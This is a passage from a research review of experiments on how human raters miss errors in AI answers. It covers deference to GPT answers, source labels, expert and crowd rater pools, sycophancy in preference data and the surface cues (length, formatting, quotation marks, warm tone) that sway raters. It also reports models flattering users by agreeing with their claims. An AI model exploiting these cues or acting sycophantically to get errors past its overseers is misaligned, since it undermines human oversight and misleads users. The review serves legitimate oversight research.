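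People got 55% of the questions right at first, little better than guessing, and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5. They would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. But someone who did that would have caught no errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of error detection here.

In the published counts, people ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, a miss rate of about 63% if anyone left undecided at 50% counts as having missed the error. They failed to accept about 18% of its right answers. Together, these rates give a sensitivity and a criterion of roughly 0.6 each. About 20% of the answers people accepted were wrong, compared with 25% if they had accepted everything.

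Some of the 72 successes involved no detection. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, so people could succeed by believing it. In another 12, people had clicked the wrong option, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of all the wrong answers, people drew contradictory statements out of GPT-3.5, pieced the answer together from separate facts, or did both.

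Half of the participants also saw GPT-3.5's arguments for both options before the conversation. In an unplanned comparison, this group was more accurate than the other when GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong (p < 0.001). Overall, the group scored 73% against 69%, and the planned test found no significant benefit. GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so improvement on those could not raise the overall score by much.

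Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right, which would make this result better than the earlier ones for two-sided arguments. But people who saw both arguments moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer in general, and there was no significant evidence that they were more selective about when to do so. Much of the gain may again have come from greater reluctance to accept any of GPT-3.5's answers, right or wrong.

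### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subjects, for $17.50 each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right for 36 questions and wrong for 12, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to check its answer.

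The two groups got 74% and 73% right, again about what they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Individual scores had a standard deviation of only two or three questions. A separate group of ten people, who searched without seeing AI answers, also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but the separate group had only ten people and was not randomly assigned.

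People rated their confidence in the two options before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after doing their research. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though they still moved further towards its right answers than its wrong ones.

The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) quotes people who had become more confident in wrong answers. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Another struggled with a legal question and relied on the fact that the AI was usually right.

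Finding no contradiction is strong evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search never turns up a contradiction to a right answer. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing should raise that chance to 94% for a specialist who would find a contradiction in 80% of wrong answers, but only to 77% for a non-specialist who would find one in 10%. People who don't know a subject also have trouble judging how good their search was.

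Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that the most accessible material on a question points to the wrong answer, which would lead both GPT-4 and an impartial reader to that answer. To rule this out, researchers would need to track the confidence of a larger group that searched without seeing GPT-4's answer.

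GPT-4's suggestions for research didn't help. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-specialist to the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer, but research still raised their confidence in wrong answers.

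These people had several times as much time per question as the crowdworkers in most of the earlier experiments, so extra time alone may not help raters who don't know what to look for. Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker for specialists or on easier material.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

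Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that test factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite pattern if cross-examination were the main reason for the success. Recchia and colleagues propose that many people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

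This would be enough to beat both the person and the model, as long as they knew different things. The transcripts don't prove it, because people probably ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so cross-examination could help on every question and still produce the same pattern. On the experiment's other task, questions about long stories that people had no time to finish reading, the number of messages was unrelated to success.

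If the proposal is right, raters catch the errors they know enough to recognize, and they will catch a smaller share as models learn more. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and a rater knows enough to catch 6 of them, a miss rate of 70%. If a newer model gets those 6 right but still gets the other 14 wrong, it makes fewer errors, but the rater's miss rate rises to 100%.

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants with a background in medicine, law or invented languages were not significantly more confident in the right answers than other participants. However, only 16 of the 116 participants, including the group without AI, reported medical experience, and only 10 reported legal experience. The analysis also pooled questions from all subject areas, so any advantage that participants with legal experience had on the legal questions would have been diluted by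 the questions on surgery and Lojban.

### Hard questions and answers that are hard to check

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied how people's failures to catch errors vary with question difficulty. They used GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models dating from 2020 to 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list or rescheduling an agenda.

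The researchers put all the questions on one scale of difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. In a separate survey, participants, mostly non-specialists, marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

Models made more errors on harder questions, but people did not reject more of the answers, even though they could see that the questions were hard. If people reject 20 of every 100 answers at every level of difficulty, they can catch at most 20 errors. That could be all the errors when 20 answers are wrong, but at most a third of them when 60 are wrong.

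People also accepted wrong answers to easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which this was rare, and found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. They attribute this to how easily people can check those answers. An anagram may take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a proposed word by comparing the letters. Checking an answer to "Which is the largest city within 98 km of Altea?" takes much the same knowledge as finding it.

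How hard an answer is to check is therefore likely to predict missed errors better than how hard the question is. A model could estimate both from the question, but a rule that sends all hard questions to specialists would waste their time on anagrams, which are hard to solve but easy to check. The error rates no longer apply, because tools and sophisticated reasoning techniques are now standard, and Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues point out that they did not test models that use them.

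### Factual slips, unsupported inferences and contradictions

How much a rater needs to know also depends on the kind of error. A factual error, such as a wrong date, usually can't be spotted from the answer alone, so the rater has to know the fact or look it up. One search may be enough if the rater picks the right detail to check. In one of the Lojban questions, GPT-4 based its choice between two translations on the claim that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", which a rater could check in a dictionary.

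A reader can sometimes catch an unsupported inference from the text alone, by checking whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasons. In law or medicine, this check may also require expertise. A reader needs no outside knowledge to catch a contradiction, but must remember one statement when reading the other.

Non-specialists should therefore find contradictions easiest to catch and factual slips hardest. The evidence for this order is indirect, since it comes from studies with different tasks. Contradictions were among the main things that helped people reject GPT-3.5's wrong answers, both in the conversations that Recchia and colleagues studied and in Si and colleagues' earlier experiment with written explanations. But people often missed the contradictions planted in the small experiment on answer length.

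Raters also have fewer chances to find contradictions than the people who questioned GPT-3.5. Those people were told in a tutorial that GPT-3.5 tended to stick to a mistake within a conversation, and were advised to reset it and ask again. A rater who sees one finished answer can't do that. Recchia and colleagues add that resetting would not work against a model that is consistently wrong, or one that deceives competently.

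### Who people think wrote the argument

Nahar and colleagues studied faulty inferences in arguments that people could judge without special knowledge. In January 2026, 505 people in the United States each rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles, on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization from too few cases or a false choice between two options. Humans had written all the comments with AI assistance, and five groups of participants saw the same set. The researchers told one group that humans had written the comments, another that AI had, and two more that humans and AI had worked together. They told the fifth group nothing about the source.

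The researchers also gave the comments and labels to three models. In the table, the gap is the average rating for sound comments minus the average for fallacious ones, so a larger gap means the raters distinguished the two more sharply.

| Stated author | People: sound comments | People: fallacious comments | People: gap | GPT-5.2: gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: gap | Claude Sonnet 4.5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
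| None given | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.78 |

When people believed that a human was the main author, the gap between their ratings of sound and flawed comments shrank by about two thirds. They rated flawed comments higher, but their ratings of sound comments hardly changed, though at about 3.8 out of 5 these had room to rise. The label therefore seems to have made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than more generous overall. Hedges, by contrast, mostly changed how willing people were to object. The groups told that a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, which fits with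 less careful reading.

The experiment measured average ratings, so it doesn't show how often raters missed errors. The gold labels are also less certain than those for factual questions, because even expert annotators disagree substantially about which comments in this dataset are fallacious.

People were nearly as discerning when text was labeled as AI-written as when it had no label. Raters who review chatbot answers usually know that AI wrote them, so the result is less worrying for them than for people who review text that someone presents as their own work with a little help from AI.

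Nahar and colleagues emphasize that source labels had no significant effect on how the models distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones. The models were therefore more consistent than people across labels, but not necessarily better at telling the comments apart. With no label or an AI label, people separated the two kinds of comments at least as sharply as any of the three models, and much more sharply than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. These comparisons are rough because people and models may use the five-point scale differently. All three models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026.

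People and models also had trouble with different fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalizations and false choices, while the models rated appeals to nature and tradition more leniently. Of these fallacies, the hasty generalization is most like an unsupported inference in a chatbot's answer. People were less confident about their ratings of it, so they may have sensed a problem they couldn't name. These differences depend on only a few examples of each fallacy, because the 48 fallacious comments were spread over eight types.

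Overall, people were almost as confident when rating fallacious comments as when rating sound ones, so a developer could not have found their mistakes by asking how sure they were. In every group that received a label, average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 for both kinds of comment. Only the group without a label was significantly less confident about the fallacious comments, by 0.11 points.

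### Teachers who had the answer in front of them

If deference came only from ignorance, it should disappear when people have both the expertise and the facts. Goulas and colleagues tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The suggested grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or to an AI grader, and the teachers then gave their own.

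When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from AI, which is 14% further. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the colleague average.

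When the suggested grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for AI. That difference wasn't significant, but its interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a combined analysis, the AI label had a significantly larger effect on harsh grades than on lenient ones, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

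The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. The suggested grade was 3 points off, and teachers who attributed it to a colleague still ended up nearly 1.5 points from the fair grade, despite the checklist. Many teachers may have stayed close to whatever number they saw first. Some may also have had their own reasons for a different grade, such as giving more weight to one of the answers. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from deference.

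The extra deference to AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. More education apparently did not reduce this deference, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human grader's, whether the grade was harsh or lenient.

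In the two label experiments, the AI label made teachers more accepting of a harsh grade, but the human label made people more accepting of a bad argument. People may expect a machine to be reliable at adding up marks but not at arguing a case, though neither experiment tested this. A source label is therefore a poor general predictor of missed errors unless the developer also knows how raters regard AI on that task.

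Specialists can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Reviewers who trust a model too little would probably miss fewer of its errors than the teachers did, but they would also overrule it more often when it was right.

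## Whether the same cues work on different raters

Some specialists defer to AI too much and others too little, so developers can't assume that different groups of raters will miss the same errors. Most experiments on cues use a single *rater pool*, a group recruited in one way, such as crowdworkers on one platform or specialists in one field.

### Three grades of stability

A cue is stable in the weakest sense if its effect has the same direction in every pool of raters, for example if crowdworkers and specialists both miss more errors in long answers. A stricter standard also requires the effect to be similar in size. The strictest standard is transfer, meaning that a predictor of missed errors fitted to one pool works on another.

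Researchers can test direction and size with a logistic regression on wrong outputs that both pools have judged:

logit P(caught) = a + b·x + g·z + d·(x·z) + item effect + rater effect

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The variable x is 1 if the output has the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and z is 1 for specialists and 0 for novices. The coefficient b is the cue's effect on novices, g is the specialists' advantage when the cue is absent, and b + d is the cue's effect on specialists. A stable cue has a d close to zero. The item and rater effects account for errors that are hard for everyone to catch and for raters who are unusually careless or alert.

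Suppose a cue lowers detection by 20 percentage points among novices but only 5 among specialists. Whether its effect is stable across the two groups depends on how many errors the specialists catch without the cue. The table shows two possibilities, with invented figures.

| | Caught without cue | Caught with cue | Change in log odds | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 40% | −0.81 | |
| Specialists who miss many errors | 70% | 65% | −0.23 | 0.58 |
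| Specialists who miss few errors | 96% | 91% | −0.86 | −0.05 |

If the specialists start at 70%, the cue affects them much less than it affects novices. If they start at 96%, it affects them about as much as novices on this scale, and they lose only 5 points because they missed few errors to begin with. A developer who only wants to know how many more errors will get through can still use the change in percentage points.

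Differences between rater pools in a cue's effect are hard to detect. Detecting a d of 0.58 with 80% power takes about 400 judgments for each combination of pool and cue, even ignoring item and rater effects. Detecting the cue's effect on novices alone takes about 100 per condition. Researchers would also need judgments of correct outputs to separate raters' sensitivity to errors from their criterion for reporting one.

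### Experts and crowdworkers

Pools of raters can differ greatly in how many errors they catch. When Krishna and colleagues recruited annotators, they asked candidates to identify summaries with planted errors. Crowdworkers with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience 90%. The freelancers also agreed with each other far more (Fleiss' κ of 0.71 against 0.15, where 0 is chance). These results are evidence about g, the general advantage, but not about d, because the task didn't vary a cue.

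Wu and Aji varied some cues by having GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in 12 versions, which differed in length, factual errors and quality of English. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons between versions, and 20 people with master's degrees made another 200. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, but those raters had no special knowledge of the subjects.

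The choices yield Elo ratings, in which a version rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time. The effects below are differences between the published ratings.

| Change to the answer | Crowdworkers | Degree holders |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words instead of 50 (average of six pairs) | +93 | +154 |
| Several major factual errors, long answer | −66 | −270 |
| Several major factual errors, short answer | −33 | −197 |
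| Grammatical errors, long answer | −76 | −54 |

Both pools preferred longer answers. For the crowdworkers, length mattered more than several major errors, while for the degree holders major errors usually mattered more. The gap between ratings of long and short answers was larger among the degree holders than among the crowdworkers, although Wu and Aji describe the degree holders as the group least biased towards length. Many crowdworkers may have chosen almost at random, which would shrink the apparent effect of every feature on their ratings. The degree holders made only about 33 comparisons involving each version, so the difference in the length effect could be due to chance. The difference for major errors in long answers is harder to attribute to chance.

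These results measure preference, but Wu and Aji also asked both groups to compare the answers on accuracy alone. Crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as correct short ones (955 versus 963). The degree holders were better at recognizing factual errors but still missed some.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professionals and crowdworkers score human and machine translations of news articles from 0 to 6. For English to German, the average scores of the ten translation sources spanned 1.84 points among professionals but only 0.46 among crowdworkers. The two groups still ranked the sources almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94 calculated from the published averages. For Chinese to English, the correlation was only 0.34. Professionals ranked the two human translations highest, while crowdworkers ranked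 one of them seventh. Part of that disagreement may be noise, because the professionals gave the machine systems very similar scores.

Freitag and colleagues also conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to compare with the original, but their evidence for a bias peculiar to crowdworkers is weak. It rests on a German translation that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. Professionals ranked this translation above every machine translation, while crowdworkers in the same experiment ranked it fifth of ten, just 0.07 points below the best machine translation. It came last only in the official ratings from that year's translation competition, and researchers and translators produced those ratings for German.

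Crowdworkers generally seem more lenient than professionals. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and edited them very little. They may have missed subtle errors, noticed them but let them pass, or worked carelessly. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), fewer than half of the crowd judgments in a 2019 competition came from workers who had passed quality control.

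Crowd ratings of summaries show a similar lack of discrimination. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied. The two groups agreed less than chance would predict on whether a summary was consistent with its source (α = −0.35). Alpha can be negative just because one group gives lower scores, so this result doesn't show that the crowd preferred the less faithful summaries.

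*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) argues that non-experts can't reliably judge whether answers are correct, so its evaluation used experts in seven fields. The law expert chose a model's answer over a human's 90% of the time, and the chemistry expert did so 50% of the time. Each of these two fields had only one expert, so the gap may reflect the individuals rather than their professions.

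Individuals within a pool can also differ widely. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators agreed only modestly on which passages to mark as errors (an F1 score of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). Freitag and colleagues had six trained professionals mark errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and the most severe recorded an error score 1.8 times that of the most lenient, despite similar workloads. When two small pools are compared, such differences can easily be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

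### Preferences in different datasets

Preference datasets offer much larger samples. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven of them for features that predict people's choices, without choosing the features in advance. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then described each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model named the features, and a regression estimated how each one related to people's choices, controlling for response length.

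Raters tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting across datasets, but other features helped in some datasets and hurt in others. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, disliked it.

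These reversals concern only preference, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. Differences between raters may not explain the reversals, because the datasets also differ in their questions and responses. For example, a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be out of place in a conversation about abortion.

Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people within a single dataset, Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. They allowed each feature's coefficient to vary by annotator. The coefficients for using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

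Ignoring these individual differences reduced accuracy only slightly. Movva and colleagues fitted a general model to annotators who had rated few conversations and applied it to those who had rated many. Learning each person's taste for lists from 16 conversations improved AUROC on their other conversations by 1.1%. This is a form of transfer between raters, but they were all recruited for the same project, and the model predicted their preferences rather than whether they missed errors.

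Formatting is also associated with winning votes in French. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a public chatbot arena run by the French government. After adjusting for other features, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The corresponding increases were 8% for length and 7% for headers, while lists had no significant association. LMSYS found positive coefficients for all four on the English-language site. The directions mostly agree, but the two analyses scale the features differently, so their effect sizes can't be compared.

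### The same people in two languages

When a study compares raters from different countries, both the language and the people differ. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested the same people in two languages by recruiting bilinguals, 45 for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw the opening words of AI answers to difficult geography questions, half of them in English, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

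People relied on emphatic answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so the models' more frequent hedges in Japanese would not necessarily protect readers. Since reliance was higher in Japanese for both hedged and emphatic answers, the difference may arise partly because people are more willing to rely on any Japanese answer that expresses a degree of certainty. Hedges in French and German had about the same effect as in English.

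The participants never saw whole answers, so the experiment measured reliance rather than missed errors. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume a hedge has the same effect after translation, even on the same person.

### Agreement with the rater's own beliefs

Length and layout look the same to every rater, but an answer that agrees with one rater's beliefs may contradict another's. A regression that includes this agreement as a predictor would need a separate value for each pair of rater and output. Suppose raters who hold a misconception catch the error in 10% of the answers that repeat it, and other raters catch it in 60%. A pool where 70% of raters hold the misconception will catch the error in 25% of these answers, while a pool where 20% hold it will catch the error in 50%. A developer can't predict this difference from the answers alone.

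The closest evidence comes from research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

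In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply endorsed it convincingly, and the other corrected it and explained why. The workers, who could not look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more plausible. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the results combine those who shared the false belief with those who didn't.

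Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded how far each response endorsed the user's claim. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

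| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers playing the user | Volunteers asking their own questions | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

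Raters in every dataset somewhat preferred answers that agreed with the prompt, often where agreement was justified. But for invalid moral claims, the preference was strong on Arena and absent in Community Alignment. Arena voters may well believe the claims in their own prompts, which would fit the idea that people favour answers that agree with them.

Other explanations are possible. The two responses on Arena usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also write better answers. Some rows of the table may contain little more than 100 comparisons per dataset, too few to distinguish −2.3 from zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had no record of what the raters believed. For a direct test, researchers could ask raters about their beliefs some weeks in advance, then show them wrong answers that match some raters' beliefs and contradict others'.

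The effect of a friendly tone may also vary from person to person. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a warm chatbot style significantly increased agreement with wrong answers but not with right ones. It had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Of the seven participants who mentioned the warmth, some liked it and others thought it made the chatbot less credible.

### Whether raters learn

The regression can also describe learning if z is the number of outputs a rater has judged. Then g shows whether raters get better at catching errors in general, and d shows whether the cue's effect weakens. None of the studies below estimates d, but several provide evidence on whether practice, feedback or warnings help.

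Practice alone doesn't seem to stop raters from relying on surface cues. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators treated dense answers and large numbers of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. They did so in all three rounds, even though the researchers had simplified the task by the last one. The study had only three evaluators, so it can't show how often this habit persists.

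Feedback is more promising. It soon taught players of the capital-cities game to ignore hedged answers that were always wrong, though real errors rarely follow such a simple rule. *SNaC* (2022), a study of errors in book summaries, compared each crowdworker's annotations with those of experts and gave workers individual feedback, along with a complete set of expert annotations for one summary. Workers tended to disagree about whether a summary gave enough context for a person or event it mentioned, because they had different ideas of how much context a reader needs. Every worker received feedback, so the study has no untrained group for comparison.

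Warnings may make people more cautious without helping them find errors. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which simple, persistent disclaimers could reduce overreliance on the model. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding direct answers also reduced it, but these methods often took more time and didn't reliably help people decide when to rely on the model.

Experience outside the laboratory might teach people to distrust polished prose. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked 192 people in German-speaking countries how encountering false output had affected them, and found that they adjusted their trust to the context. These accounts don't show whether people now catch more errors. In the French votes, from a dataset released in July 2026, formatting was still associated with winning after several years of widespread chatbot use, but the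 votes don't show whether the association had weakened.

Comparing a study from 2023 with one from 2026 wouldn't settle this either, because the models, tasks and raters have all changed. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly on new outputs of similar difficulty, or give old outputs to new raters recruited in the same way as the original ones.

### Predicting one pool's misses from another's

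None of these studies fitted a predictor of missed errors to one pool of raters and tested it on another. In a fair test, both pools would judge the same mix of right and wrong outputs. Researchers would fit one predictor to each pool, then use both to predict which errors one of the pools misses in new outputs. The difference in accuracy would show how much is lost by training on the other pool.

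A predictor fitted to one group of raters can show which outputs another group is more likely to misjudge, yet be wrong about how often they will do so. In the invented example, a predictor fitted to novices would expect misses on 60% of wrong outputs with the cue and 40% of those without it, while the weaker specialists actually miss 35% and 30%. A developer could still use the predictor to decide which outputs to check first, but it would greatly overestimate the number of misses and the benefit of removing the cue. A few specialist verdicts could correct the predicted overall miss rate, but correcting the estimated effect of the cue would take many more.

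In the nearest existing work, *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what share of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five ratings from women. But toxicity has no gold label, so predicting who will object to a comment differs from predicting who will overlook a false statement.

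Amin and colleagues also found that reasoning could make the models' estimates worse, because the models drifted from predicting the group's opinion to applying their own standard. A model predicting which errors raters will miss could fail similarly, by predicting whether an answer is wrong instead of whether a given group of raters would notice.

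## How well raters' misses can be predicted, and at what cost

Suppose a developer wants to predict whether a particular rater will catch a known error in an output. The prediction can use anything visible in the output, such as its length, tone or citations, and perhaps some facts about the rater. Working out whether the answer is right doesn't help, because every output in the test is wrong.

No published study seems to have predicted raters' misses from surface features and tested those predictions on new outputs. The closest studies predict which of two explanations people choose, whether people think a machine wrote a text, or what score a rater gives.

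### What a good prediction has to beat

If raters catch 60% of errors, always predicting "caught" is right 60% of the time, so a predictor with 65% accuracy improves on that by only 5 points. If raters catch 90% of errors, 90% accuracy is no improvement. AUROC avoids this problem because a predictor that gives every output the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever share of errors raters catch.

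Small improvements in prediction take a lot of data to confirm. Showing that 65% accuracy beats a 60% base rate, with 80% power, takes about 740 new errors, each judged by a rater. If a model errs in one in 20 outputs, researchers would need gold labels for almost 15,000 outputs to find that many. Planting errors avoids most of this work, but raters may miss planted errors for different reasons than natural ones.

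A predictor can save effort in four ways. It may need few labelled examples, use few features (such as a word count and a check for quotation marks), work on new pools of raters without new labels (which nobody has tested), or take less effort than finding out whether the answer is true. A predictor may do some of these and not others. For example, counting quotation marks takes little effort, but a developer may need thousands of labels to learn how much weight to give the count, and thousands more for each new pool of raters.

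### Which explanations quiz players chose

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and answered 30% to 80% of the questions correctly. Teams of up to three people each picked two agents to play with.

In one phase, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it, and teams could mute agents they didn't trust. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. In the other phase, a team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, 42.8% of the teams' first answers and 81.7% of their final answers were right.

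Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. They computed 49 from the text, including readability and the share of hedging words, and had GPT-4o rate the other eight, including how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. For each feature, they then fitted one logistic regression to predict whether the agent's answer was right and another to predict which of two explanations the team chose.

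The presence of quotation marks predicted the team's choice with 70% accuracy, similarity in meaning between the explanation and the question with 66%, and the share of words they had in common with 63%. GPT-4o's ratings predicted whether the answer was right with 70% to 76% accuracy, but the team's choice with only 44% to 58%, where 50% is chance. Gor and colleagues conclude that people rely on surface signals, while the quality of the reasoning is what indicates a right answer. Only one feature, whether the explanation cited specific clues from the question, was among the best predictors of both the team's choice and a right answer.

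These figures probably overstate the contrast. A randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time, so 76% accuracy is a gain of about 17 points over always guessing "right", while predicting from quotation marks gained 20 points over a coin flip. A high rating from GPT-4o may also mostly identify easy questions, on which both agents tend to be right, and that wouldn't help predict which of two explanations a team will choose. When teams didn't know the answer and had to decide which agent to trust, they found the right answer 83% of the time, so their choices can't have depended on superficial features alone.

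Some agents may also have used quotation marks more than others. If an agent that usually quoted the question had a good record, teams may have chosen it for its record. A regression with a single feature can't separate these possibilities. One of the researchers watched recordings of the tournaments and noted the reasons teams gave. When the agents' answers conflicted, teams cited their own knowledge for 75% of their choices and the agents' explanations for 10%.

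The description of the regressions mentions no held-out data. If the regressions used about 300 choices, roughly the number of conflicts in the analysis of teams' reasons, the best of 57 useless features would reach about 57% by luck. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain 70%, though this is less certain than it would be with 300 independent choices, because the same nine teams chose repeatedly.

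Choosing an explanation is also different from missing an error. Gor and colleagues report that teams that started with a right answer abandoned it for an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases, which is consistent with 11 out of 666. But in 604 of those 666 cases, at least one agent agreed with the team. In the other 62, teams switched to a wrong answer about 13% of the time.

The 1.7% also leaves out teams that had no right answer to abandon. In about half of all decisions, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in the one it had. In those decisions, teams adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time, and the agents were right in 73% of these cases. The rules describe no penalty for a wrong answer in this phase, so a team had little reason to reject an answer it doubted unless it had a better one.

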